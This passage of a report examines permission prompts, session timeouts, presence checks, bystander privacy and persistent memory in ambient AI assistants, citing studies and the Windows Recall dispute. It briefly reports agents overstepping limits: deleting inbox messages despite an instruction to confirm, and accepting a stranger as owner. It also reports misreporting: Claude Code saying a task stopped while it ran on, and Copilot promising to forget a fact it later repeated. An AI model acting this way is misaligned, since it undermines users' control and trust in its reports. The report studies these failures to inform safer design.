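Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, analysed 290 reports and traced part of the problem to user review in 105 of them. Eighty of those reports involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

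The most useful test is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), because Yan knew which actions the user had asked for. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

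One group had to approve or deny every action. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they clearly weren't clicking at random. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. These participants saw far fewer prompts but blocked only 54% of the unrequested actions. If fatigue were the main problem, they should have done better than the first group. However, the whole study took about 11 minutes, which is hardly enough time to get tired of prompts.

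A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group did worst, blocking only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited extra participants for the third group alone, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than a full randomised trial.

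Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since an action can go beyond what the user asked for without going against their wishes. About 90% of the people who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many travellers would be glad of the call.

Prompts stopped more than half of the unrequested actions when people were fresh, and 18 prompts a day is bearable. An ambient assistant that takes hundreds of actions a day would need to limit its prompts to a small share of them. The best candidates are actions whose prompts people already say they read.

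Another way to cut prompts is to predict the user's answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study of how users make permission decisions, as a step towards automating those decisions. The researchers included unnecessary types of data in five of their 20 permission questions to see how mistakes or manipulation might affect the answers. This check matters because a system that learned from a user's mistakes would repeat them, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

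### Permissions that end by themselves

A permission that covers only one task could reduce prompts without lasting forever. The woman could approve one table for four, on Friday, at one restaurant, and the assistant would need nothing more from her at 02:10. Developers seem open to this kind of limit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81% said they were more likely to grant a permission with a clearly limited scope.

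The difficulty is deciding what belongs to the task. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant helped with an airport trip and offered to add $12 of travel insurance. Someone has to decide whether permission to arrange the trip covers the insurance. The AI model in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones. If the system had refused those ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have blocked everything the user hadn't requested but also failed at part of the job. This suggests that a model can tell reasonably well which actions belong to a task, at least in a short script where nobody is trying to mislead it.

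Sorting actions into types was less reliable. Yan built a classifier that labelled the likely consequences of software tools from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

A stricter approach is to write the limits into the permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that, as Yan describes it, reuses an earlier approval only within set boundaries on the tool and its inputs. Under such a rule, booking a second table at the same restaurant on Saturday would need a new approval. The drawback is another prompt whenever the plan changes slightly, for example if the only free table seats six.

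Even narrow permissions can together allow something the user would have refused. Suppose a man lets an assistant read his calendar and post to his neighbourhood's group chat. He has no reason to object to either permission alone, but together they would let the assistant announce that his house will be empty next week. One interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is meant to address this by linking each request to the agent's earlier actions and organising them around their cumulative consequences.

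The timing of prompts within a task also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end. For an overnight job, the best time to ask may be before the user leaves. The woman could say at 21:04 whether a table at 20:30 would do, but she can't at 02:10.

A task permission doesn't help with an endless job such as the weekly meal plan. An expiry date is the obvious addition, and a rough calculation shows what it could achieve. Suppose a permission expires every T days and the assistant then asks to renew it. If the user stops needing the permission at a random moment, the next renewal prompt arrives T/2 days later on average. Suppose also that she approves each renewal out of habit with probability p. The permission then outlives its purpose by an average of

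T/2 + Tp/(1 − p) days.

If permissions expire after 30 days and the user always reads the renewal prompt, a permission she no longer needs stays active for another 15 days on average. If she approves two-thirds of renewals without thinking, roughly the rate at which Yan's third group approved unrequested actions, the average rises to 75 days. At 93%, the approval rate for Claude Code, it is about 414 days. These rates come from other settings and are only illustrations, but they show that expiry dates depend on the user's attention, as every other prompt does.

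A better design would let the permission lapse silently and ask again only when the assistant next needs it, which is how Android treats "Only this time". The user would then see the request next to a specific job, which makes it easier to judge than a question about renewing access to her calendar. But the assistant may next need the permission at night, so for scheduled work it should check the expiry date in advance and ask while she is still around.

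A 30-day expiry would keep the number of prompts manageable. Someone with 12 permissions would answer at most about three prompts a week. With a 24-hour expiry, she would answer up to 12 a day and would probably look for a way to turn them off.

Confirming who is giving the permission requires a presence check, because none of these limits does that. Other people whose voices or messages the assistant handles may not have agreed to anything.

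### After a pause

A permission may also have to survive an interruption, such as a restart or a month with the agent turned off. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI carry over when a user resumes a saved conversation. All three coding agents ran without their interactive screens.

The earlier content came back, but the permission mode, which sets how freely the agent may act, did not. A scheduled task also persisted in Claude Code, although it did not run in that test. Li and colleagues had expected from their initial analysis that permissions would return too.

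An agent can resume its old jobs without its old permissions. This is often safer, because the agent has to ask again before it does anything serious. But if the user had restricted the agent more than the default settings do, returning to those defaults after a pause would give it more freedom than she wanted. She might not notice, since the conversation on her screen would look the same.

Li and colleagues also found that helper agents inherit the permissions of the agent that starts them. In all 45 runs, a helper could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent agent could. A permission that a user gives to one agent for one task may therefore reach several others, and it should end for all of them at the same time. In one test, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task, but the underlying process kept running, so pressing a stop button or withdrawing a permission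 might not halt work that has already begun.

These tests covered specific versions of three tools for programmers, and an assistant in an operating system may behave differently, but the lesson about enforcement applies more widely. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, and watched it start deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. A model may lose track of an instruction given in conversation, or misread it. Li and colleagues argue that the software around the model has to enforce such limits. They make the same argument about time, because a model may have the wrong date. An expiry date is only useful if the system checks it against a clock that the model can't influence.

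They also recommend that an agent ask again about any schedules it restores. Google's Spark restarts paused jobs automatically. Before it does, Google could have it show the user a list of those jobs, with the permissions each one needs and the date she granted them. Someone returning after four months could keep the news digest, drop the hotel search for a holiday she has already taken, and let the permissions for that search lapse.

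## Checking who is present: the user, other users and people nearby

A permission belongs to a particular person, so an assistant needs a way to tell whether that person is answering its prompt. In a presence check, the user scans her face, touches a fingerprint sensor or types a PIN, and the device treats her as present. The check is good evidence that she is there at the time, but weaker evidence later because she may have left.

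### What the two time limits protect against

NIST prefers sessions to a presence check before every action, because people who must repeatedly prove their identity find workarounds. For example, they let software store their PIN and enter it for them, so the PIN is no longer evidence that anyone is there.

A session's inactivity timeout and overall timeout protect against different dangers. Suppose a man signs in to a tax website on a shared office computer at 09:00 and walks away at 12:00 without logging out. If the inactivity timeout is 15 minutes, the site locks at 12:15, and a colleague who sits down at 12:30 can't get in. If it is an hour, the colleague finds the session open and his clicks keep restarting the timer, so only the overall timeout can stop him. If that is 24 hours, he can carry on until 09:00 the next day. The overall timeout also applies to a thief who copies the session's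 secret key to another computer and keeps using the session there.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives time limits for three levels of security. Level 1 accepts a password alone. Level 2 requires two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical device, and is the minimum for US federal agencies that put personal information online. Level 3 requires a cryptographic device that resists phishing. The 12-hour limit at Level 3 is mandatory, and the other limits are recommendations. The current version replaced *Digital Identity Guidelines*, an earlier revision by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, on 1 August 2025.

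The table applies these limits to the restaurant case, in which the woman signs in at 21:00 on Tuesday and last speaks at 21:04. The last column assumes that the booking site counts the agent's visits as activity and that no reservation becomes available.

| Level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit | Session ends if only her actions count | Session ends if the agent's visits count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
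| 1 | 30 days | None required | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| 2 | 24 hours | 1 hour | 22:04 on Tuesday | 21:00 on Wednesday |
| 3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 21:19 on Tuesday | 09:00 on Wednesday |

If only the user's actions count, a Level 2 site signs her out about four hours before the cancellation at 02:10. If the agent's visits count too, she stays signed in and the agent can book the table. NIST's wording could support either reading, because it defines the limit by activity "from the subscriber" (the user) but lets "session activity" restart the timer. The two phrases meant much the same thing before agents could act in a user's session.

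To keep a Level 2 search going until Friday, she would have to sign in again on Wednesday and Thursday evenings, unless the agent could do it for her. Many sites let people sign in through an account with a company such as Google. NIST warns that the site's session is separate from the account provider's. When the site's session expires, the provider may confirm her identity to the site again without asking her to do anything, and an agent working in her browser could perhaps press the sign-in button itself. The site can guard against this if the provider tells it when she last proved her identity. A confirmation prompt like Spark's would also help if she was awake to answer it.

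Services can also look for signs of fraud throughout a session. NIST mentions several warning signs, including a sign-in from an unexpected place and one from a cloud service's network. An agent that runs in a data centre while its user sleeps could show both signs every night, and the site might respond by asking the user to prove that she is there.

### Windows Recall: capturing and reading

Windows Recall saves pictures of a PC's screen so the user can search them later, for instance by typing "red barn". Microsoft released it widely in April 2025 as an optional feature of recent PCs with AI chips. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall* (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it.

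According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Recall takes snapshots periodically as long as the screen keeps changing. Before it saves the first one, the user has to pass a check with Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft describes no later check that the same person is still at the keyboard. Recall may therefore save a message that appears while the user is away, or a friend's search for a clinic on the user's unlocked laptop.

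Users have some control over what Recall saves. An icon shows when it is saving snapshots and lets them pause it. Recall also skips private browsing in supported browsers and tries to filter out passwords and card numbers. On a company PC with no time limit set for keeping snapshots, Windows deletes the oldest ones only when they fill their allotted space, which is 150 GB on a one-terabyte drive.

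Reading the snapshots has much stricter rules. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains them.

1. Windows encrypts each snapshot and keeps the keys in an enclave, a part of memory that even an administrator can't read.
2. To search or view snapshots, the user must pass a Windows Hello check. She can use a PIN if the face or fingerprint sensor breaks.
3. The enclave then decrypts what she asks for and releases it to the program that displays it.
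4. After a while the authorisation expires, and she has to pass another check. Microsoft's post does not say how long this takes.
5. Recall also limits how fast anyone can make requests, so that a malicious program can't flood it with searches.

Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* adds that changing the settings also requires Windows Hello.

A friend who borrows a laptop is inside its owner's login session, but he can't open Recall because he can't pass the face scan. This is a benefit of putting a short session with its own check inside a long one.

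In the European Economic Area, users can export their Recall snapshots to other apps and websites, and one option exports every new snapshot "from now on". Microsoft requires a Windows Hello check before an export starts. A continuous export then runs until the user turns it off or resets Recall, with a reminder every 30 days that it is still running. A face scan in January could therefore authorise copying a snapshot in June.

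### The 2026 dispute over Recall

Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024 after Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, showed that an early version kept its data in an unencrypted database. Microsoft added the enclave and the Windows Hello checks in the redesign. On 6 March 2026 Hagenah told Microsoft that the new version still had a gap. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he showed that once the user had passed the check, other software running in the same Windows account could obtain Recall's data without administrator rights.

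Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" and did not object to the encryption. He criticized the weaker protection that snapshots get after they leave the enclave. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* takes its title from his summary of the problem. His tool waited for the user to pass the Windows Hello check instead of defeating it.

Microsoft closed the case on 3 April and classed the finding as "not a vulnerability". It said the access Hagenah demonstrated was consistent with Recall's intended protections and did not bypass a security boundary. It also said the timeout and limits on requests reduce the harm malicious queries can do.

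Microsoft's argument depends on where the boundaries in Windows are. Windows separates one person's account from another's, but it generally lets programs in an account act for its owner. A malicious program running in that account can already do a lot of damage, including taking its own screenshots. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix would probably require overhauling the foundations of Windows.

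That argument has a weakness, because a program that takes its own screenshots captures only what appears after it starts running, while Recall could give it months of earlier material. Microsoft had raised this danger in its 2024 post, which described the timeout as a way to restrict malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's authentication.

"Restrict" is a weaker promise than "prevent", so Microsoft may be right by its own definition. The timeout is a less convincing answer. Windows Central reports that the tool's access could last long after the user had stopped using Recall, and outsiders can't easily judge how much the timeout helps without a published length. Hagenah also found that software could obtain some recent snapshots, and delete the whole archive, without any Windows Hello check, so the timeout does not limit those actions.

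The check shows that the user is present, but not which program will benefit from her presence. This matters more for an ambient assistant than for most software, because programs routinely act on the user's behalf. Giving each agent a separate account, as Microsoft's agent workspace preview does, should help, since Recall doesn't share snapshots between accounts.

The dispute also shows why capturing and reading need separate limits. A reading session may be short, but it can expose everything that a much longer capturing session has saved. Stealing a full 180-day archive exposes six times as many days of someone's life as stealing a 30-day one, however quickly the authorisation expires. A shorter timeout reduces the opportunities for theft, but limiting how much can be stolen requires capturing less or deleting it sooner.

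### When a second person speaks

A face scan works for someone holding a phone, but people often talk to an assistant from across a room. Suppose a man unlocks the tablet in his kitchen, asks the assistant to explain medical results in his email, and goes out to the garden. His sister comes in and asks, "What was I looking at earlier?" The login session and the conversation are still his, so if the assistant assumes that whoever speaks is the owner, it will tell her about his results.

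Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call this the single-user assumption. They reviewed 58 studies in which an assistant built around one person came to involve somebody else, and catalogued 118 risks. The studies supported 94 of these with their own evidence, such as experiments or interviews, and the rest with conceptual arguments. The largest group, with 52 risks, concerned private information reaching the wrong person. In one study, a user asked a voice assistant about something sensitive that another user had said, and the assistant repeated it. Other studies found that assistants in homes, care settings and shared cars attached one person's history to someone else.

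These studies show that such failures happen but not how common they are. Thirty of the 58 were preprints, and only six of the risks arose in households or families, compared with 31 in organisations.

An assistant can use voice recognition to tell people apart, comparing each speaker with stored voice samples and opening the profile that matches. Several studies in the review did this, with a separate profile and memory for each person. But a match shows only that the speech resembles a stored voice, and a recording or a close relative may also match. Chen and colleagues describe assistants that mistook a similar-sounding person for the user, so that the other speaker could change a request or obtain the user's information. They found no tested protection against this failure.

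Small error rates add up with frequent use. Suppose the assistant mistakes the owner's brother for the owner in 1% of his requests, and fails to recognise the owner in 5% of the owner's. If each of them speaks to it 30 times a day, the brother passes as the owner about twice a week, and the owner has to identify himself some other way about ten times a week. If the developer made the match stricter, the assistant would accept the brother less often but reject the owner more often.

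Recognizing a voice would be acceptable for choosing whose playlist to play, but not for making a payment. NIST accepts a biometric as proof of identity only when it is used with a physical device. A face scan on a phone can meet this rule because the phone is the device. A voice from across the kitchen doesn't come with a device, so for a payment the assistant could send a request to the owner's phone and wait for a face scan there.

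Voice has the advantage that every spoken request brings new evidence of who is speaking, whereas a face scan at 09:00 can't show who is talking at 09:20. A developer could therefore use voice recognition mainly to close a private session when the speaker seems to change, and rely on stronger checks to open one. If the assistant closes the session by mistake, the owner only has to scan his face again, but if it mistakes his sister for him, she hears his medical results.

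Even perfect recognition leaves two problems. One is that the user may be with someone who shouldn't learn the answer. If the man asks about his results while his sister is still in the kitchen, the assistant will reveal them to her even though it has identified him correctly. The review cites a study in which models leaked more private information in group conversations than in one-to-one chats.

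An assistant that recognizes a person still needs to know what that person is allowed to do. A teenager may have her parents' approval to turn on the heating but not to order a new phone, and somebody has to tell the assistant this. Researchers have tested systems that link each person's identity to a record of their permissions. These systems also have to handle people who lie about who they are, since some long-lived agents in the review accepted superficial signs that a stranger was their owner.

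Separate profiles also matter when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In studies of shared accounts, people left out sensitive details, deleted their history or moved to private accounts because they expected others to look. Some private questions about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved. But an assistant that keeps people's profiles separate has to store more about who said what, and Chen and colleagues warn that this makes people's participation easier to trace.

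### People who are not using the assistant

A bystander is a person who is not an assistant's user but whose speech, image or data the assistant handles. Bystanders need not be in the room. If a man with Recall switched on opens a message from his sister, Recall may save it without her agreement. According to Windows Central, the private messaging app Signal has introduced a feature that blocks Recall from capturing its contents, so she can choose to write to him there. She has no such choice when she is speaking to someone who wears a listening watch.

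On a watch, Siri Recap summarises conversations and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech. Apple has designed safeguards for people nearby. According to Apple, neither feature saves audio. They don't identify speakers or label them "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", though a summary may include names that people mention. Siri Recap gives priority to conversations that include the wearer over those of people passing by, and it should leave out financial details, identity numbers and some other sensitive information. Apple also advises users to consider the people around them when a conversation might be private.

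Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* contrasts this with gadgets that record entire conversations. If no recording exists, nobody can leak it, play it to an employer or demand it in a lawsuit.

The absence of labels gives bystanders only limited protection. If a friend tells the wearer over lunch that she is getting divorced, the wearer will know whose divorce the summary is about. The summaries can also be fairly detailed. One shown by Six Colors, titled "Personal Training Routine", included a three-day workout plan and next steps. Apple lets users have summaries deleted automatically within seven days, but they can also save them or export them to other apps.

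Live Rewind warns people nearby with a chime that plays even in silent mode, and the watch also shows an animation and a microphone symbol. But the warning comes after the watch has recorded what a bystander just said, so it can only help them be careful about what they say next.

Siri Recap sends its start and stop notices only to the wearer, so other people in the room get no signal. Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, identifies this as a drawback for them. The feature's pauses depend on the wearer's headphones, regardless of what bystanders want. Apple's age limit applies only to users, so the watch may still summarise what a child says to an adult wearing it.

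Whittaker (2026) points out in *Watch what you say* that Apple has not explained how bystanders can opt out. He credits Apple's privacy design and worries more about companies that may copy the idea with less care. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him that Apple's approach protects its customers' data but does little for anyone else. Another privacy advocate, Em, conceded that people have always been free to take notes on their conversations, but objected that the watch makes this normal at all times and in every setting. People who take notes by hand usually do so in view of others, and rarely all day.

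### US recording law

Some US states require everyone in a conversation to consent before anyone records it. Whittaker cites a Bloomberg report that lawyers already see a conflict between Apple's features and the law in several states. Apple's natural defence is that it makes no recording. Lovejoy (2026), in *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy*, thinks courts will probably have to decide whether this is enough.

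According to *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, all-party consent laws such as California's usually cover eavesdropping as well as recording. A watch could arguably eavesdrop on a conversation even if it deletes the sound immediately.

The wearer, though, is normally part of the conversation, so a court might also have to decide who was eavesdropping. A similar question has come up in a case against Otter.AI, which sells an AI transcription tool. *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026) describes a claim under California's privacy law that the tool acts as a third party in the conversation. Apple could reply that it has no access to the audio or text on its servers. A court would then have to consider whether software can be a third party when nobody at the company can hear or read what it processes.

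When a device starts listening by accident, even its owner hasn't agreed to the session. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts a whistleblower's 2019 claim that Siri often switched on by accident, sometimes at the sound of a zipper, and captured private speech. Apple denied the allegations in the lawsuit that followed, and later settled it.

For now, Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends asking everyone for consent whenever AI takes notes. It suggests methods including a spoken script, a line in the calendar invitation and a roll call. These work for a meeting, which has a start time and a guest list, but they would be hard to use with Siri Recap, which can run through a whole working day. The wearer consents once, when she sets the schedule, but for everyone else the session is a single conversation. If she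 has 20 conversations that day, she has to ask 20 times, and again whenever somebody joins halfway through.

Researchers have proposed better protections for bystanders, including visible signs that a device is processing speech, real-time consent and a way to opt out, but few have tested them. Of the 118 risks in their review, Chen and colleagues found a tested response to 32, only a proposal for 70 and nothing for 16. The tested methods include audio filters that remove incidental speakers' voices and a headset system that crops its camera images and asks the user before uploading them.

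If a colleague opts out of a watch's notes, the watch would have to recognise her voice in later conversations to leave her out, which means storing a voice sample from someone who asked it to store nothing. A watch that kept only its wearer's speech would not need this sample, but its notes on a conversation would omit the other person's answers.

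## Memory that carries over from one conversation to the next

An assistant used to lose whatever it had learned about a user, or about anyone speaking nearby, when the conversation closed. Closing a conversation was therefore a crude but dependable privacy control that users got without having to ask. Persistent memory, the information an assistant keeps after a conversation and can use in later ones, removes that control.

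*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) describes a popular method of storing statements about the user as text and placing them before the current conversation. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie et al., 2026), a set of tests for agents' memory systems, describes software that searches memory before each reply and stores the exchange straight after it. This software has already saved the whole conversation by the time the user closes it, so closing it does not reset anything.

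### Four stores

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her assistant to help her prepare for an interview at a rival firm, then deletes the chat. Information about the interview could be stored in four places, and deleting the chat clears only one of them.

| Store | What it holds | After she deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The conversation | Gone |
| Saved facts | "Has an interview at a rival firm on 9 June" | Stays, unless deletion also covers saved facts |
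| Search index of personal data | The recruiter's emails and a calendar entry | Stays, because the emails and the entry still exist |
| Inferred conclusions | "Will probably leave her job this summer" | Stays, unless the system recorded where the conclusion came from |

A week later she asks for help with a note to her manager about the autumn timetable, and the assistant's draft includes an offer to hand over her projects "before I go". That phrase could have come from any of the last three stores.

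Real products also keep remembered data in separate stores. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between conversations, found from official documentation that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* describes conversations in the Siri app, transcripts of requests that the device keeps to personalise Siri, and suggestions that the device bases on emails, messages, browsing history and contacts. To delete the transcripts, the user has to turn Siri off.

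Information can also remain after a user tries to delete it. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a user asked Microsoft's Copilot to remove a sensitive fact. Copilot removed the fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but mentioned it in a later reply because it was still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete a single prompt, but the assistant's replies to that prompt may repeat what the user wrote. In another example, after the two messages that gave a user's location were deleted, a reader could still work it out from two later ones.

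### Asking an assistant to forget

Goel and colleagues tested 100 requests to delete a fact. They asked the agent about the fact before and after each request, and counted a success only if the agent had known the answer and then stopped revealing it. Their own prototype, MilaMem, succeeded 47 times and a system called Letta 19 times. Three others never succeeded, but the way the researchers had connected them, none could act on a request in everyday language. No system succeeded on more than 4% of requests to correct a fact, partly because the agent also had to update every other answer that depended on that fact.

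Even MilaMem's successful deletions were incomplete, because it hides a deleted memory from search but keeps the text in a raw log. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) reports an experiment that removed an exchange's own entries from a model's memory. An attack could still tell the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced the remaining entries.

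Commercial assistants differ widely in how much they leak after their memory is deleted. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested several after a complete deletion and, in one of its two test conditions, found leakage rates of 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. The details ChatGPT leaked included health histories and drug use. The gap suggests that much more thorough deletion is feasible, although Gemini and Claude may also have stored less to begin with.

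### How long the records last

A time limit spares the user from having to remember what to delete. Apple's records follow several different clocks.

| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Siri conversations | Forever by default, or 30 days or one year if the user chooses |
| Siri Recap summaries | Up to 7 days with automatic deletion, unless the user saves them |
| Data about Siri requests, such as their category and whether they succeeded | Up to two years at Apple, under a changing identifier not tied to the user's account |

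Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* describes the options for keeping conversations and objects to the default because health questions and half-written messages build up into a detailed record. Apple chose to keep Recap's summaries for a much shorter time, perhaps because they also contain other people's words.

Suppose a man sets Siri to keep conversations for 30 days. On 1 December he asks it about a symptom, and Recap summarises his talk with a doctor. With the seven-day limit, the summary is deleted on 8 December. The Siri conversation is deleted on 31 December, but Apple may keep data about the request until December 2028. An email from the doctor stays in his mailbox until he deletes it, so Siri can keep making suggestions from it.

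The 30-day limit also depends on when a conversation counts as over. If the clock starts with the first message, Siri might delete a conversation the user is still using. If it restarts with every message, a conversation the user returns to each month might never expire.

On company PCs with no time limit for saved snapshots, only storage space determines how long Microsoft's Recall keeps them. Someone whose screen rarely changes will therefore keep a longer history than someone who uses their PC all day, which is odd for a privacy setting. Gemini offers to save past conversations and lets users delete them one at a time, but this helps only with conversations they remember having.

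### Google's encrypted memory

Google plans to keep memory on servers without being able to read it. Private AI Compute is its cloud system for running Gemini on sensitive data in isolated hardware. Until now the system has been stateless, erasing all context when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory for it on 23 September. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how a request would work.

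1. The user's device opens an encrypted channel to an enclave, a sealed part of the server. Only her devices hold the keys to her memory.
2. The enclave decrypts the information in isolated memory.
3. The model processes the request, and the enclave saves any new context.
4. The enclave encrypts everything again.

Google says the design could let a user look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and call them up later on a laptop, but it does not present this as a current feature. It has published a technical brief, the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof record of its server software, which a device can use to check the software before sending anything.

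Apple has kept its own servers stateless, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* still lists stateless computation as a core requirement, even for the part that now runs in Google's cloud. Even so, Chung and Badhe point out that in a longer conversation an encrypted cache persists from one turn to the next, though the servers can't read it between turns without keys from the user's device. Google's memory, by contrast, would last across whole sessions and devices.

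If the encryption keys exist only on a user's devices, destroying them would make the stored memory unreadable. That could be a more dependable way to make an assistant forget everything than asking it to, but it wouldn't help someone who wants it to forget only one job interview.

Google is also protecting data on the phone, where an assistant may rely on a knowledge graph, a map of the connections between people, events and topics in someone's emails, messages and calendar. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes an isolated vault for such data that should stay secure even if an attacker takes over the rest of the operating system.

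Both designs keep unauthorised people, including thieves and Google's own staff, from reading the memory. Neither controls what the assistant does with a fact once it has legitimately read it. In the interview case, the assistant could tell the woman's manager that she was leaving even if the encryption worked perfectly. Recall has a similar limit, since its vault protects snapshots only until an authorised search retrieves them.

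### The right fact in the wrong place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong in that note. Under this theory, information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), those norms depend on the type of information, its sender, recipient and subject, and the terms on which it is shared. The woman told her assistant about the interview so that it could help her prepare. Passing the news to a recruiter would fit those terms, but passing the same news to her manager would not.

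KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, describe a harder case. A cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis talks to a chatbot about the fear of the cancer returning, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. Using what it remembers from the earlier conversation, the chatbot writes a draft that leaves out the cancer but mentions routine hospital check-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software then rates the survivor as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that every step was lawful and that the harm came from the steps in combination, so someone who reviewed any one step would find nothing to correct. The applicant could have read the form before sending it, but people use an assistant for forms partly to avoid that work.

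When assistants forgot each conversation, they kept the health talk separate from the insurance form without being designed to, provided the survivor opened a new chat. An assistant with memory needs a deliberate rule to keep them separate. KC and colleagues want systems to store the limits of the original setting along with the fact, and to enforce those limits instead of retrieving whatever is most relevant. Relevance is a poor guide here because it would lead the assistant to bring up a likely departure when helping with an autumn timetable.

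### Chung and Badhe's audit

Chung and Badhe looked for rules of this kind in the public documentation of four platform features. Their 2026 audit starts from six ways in which an operating system's AI can fail on privacy:

- Access expansion: an app or assistant reaches data that its task does not call for.
- Context assembly and collapse: material from one part of a person's life shapes another.
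- Inference amplification: the system produces a sensitive fact that no source stated.
- Persistence and secondary use: data stays available after the task it was for.
- Actionable disclosure: the assistant takes an action, such as sending a message, under the influence of data outside the task.
- Governance drift: an update changes what a feature reads, keeps or may do after somebody reviewed it.

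Each feature was scored on five kinds of control. A 0 means there is evidence that the control is missing, a 1 means there is a broad policy or setting, a 2 means there is a control specific to the feature, and a 3 means there is an enforced control with tests to prove it. A score is undetermined if the documents left a necessary point open.

| Feature | Access to data | Keeping contexts apart | Memory | Tools and outside routes | Accountability |
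|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android's AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft's Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

All four got a 1 for keeping contexts apart. Their documents describe broad boundaries, such as which account or recipient may see data, but no limits specific to a task. An account boundary wouldn't have helped the woman, because her interview and timetable belong to the same account.

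Recall and Private Cloud Compute have identical rows, although Recall stores months of screenshots and Private Cloud Compute promises to keep nothing after a request. Each got a 2 for memory because it documents what it does, so the scores don't rank the systems by privacy. No system could get the highest score, which requires test results, because Chung and Badhe ran no tests. Both work for Google, as did the colleague who checked the scoring and agreed with 19 of the 20 scores. The one disagreement, over AICore, ended with the more cautious score.

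They also propose measuring deletion by planting an item, deleting it, and calculating the share of tested stores in which it no longer appears. In their example, a single meeting note produces a snippet, a summary, an inferred fact about staff, log entries and an embedding (a list of numbers that lets software search text by meaning). By this measure, the woman who emptied one store out of four would score 25%.

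### How often memory leaks

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested models using ten invented people, each with about 147 facts on matters such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each model wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. A typical task had 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

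The main score counts a fact as leaked if the model reveals it where it should not in any of five attempts at each task. By that standard, GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts, GPT-5 25%, Claude Sonnet 4 44%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 46% and Qwen-3 32B 69%. One message to a landlord disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus. GPT-4o's caution also led it to leave out necessary facts. It passed on 44% of them, the smallest share of any model tested.

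The leaks built up with use. At one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. If a fact has a chance p of leaking in each message, the chance that it has leaked at least once after n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

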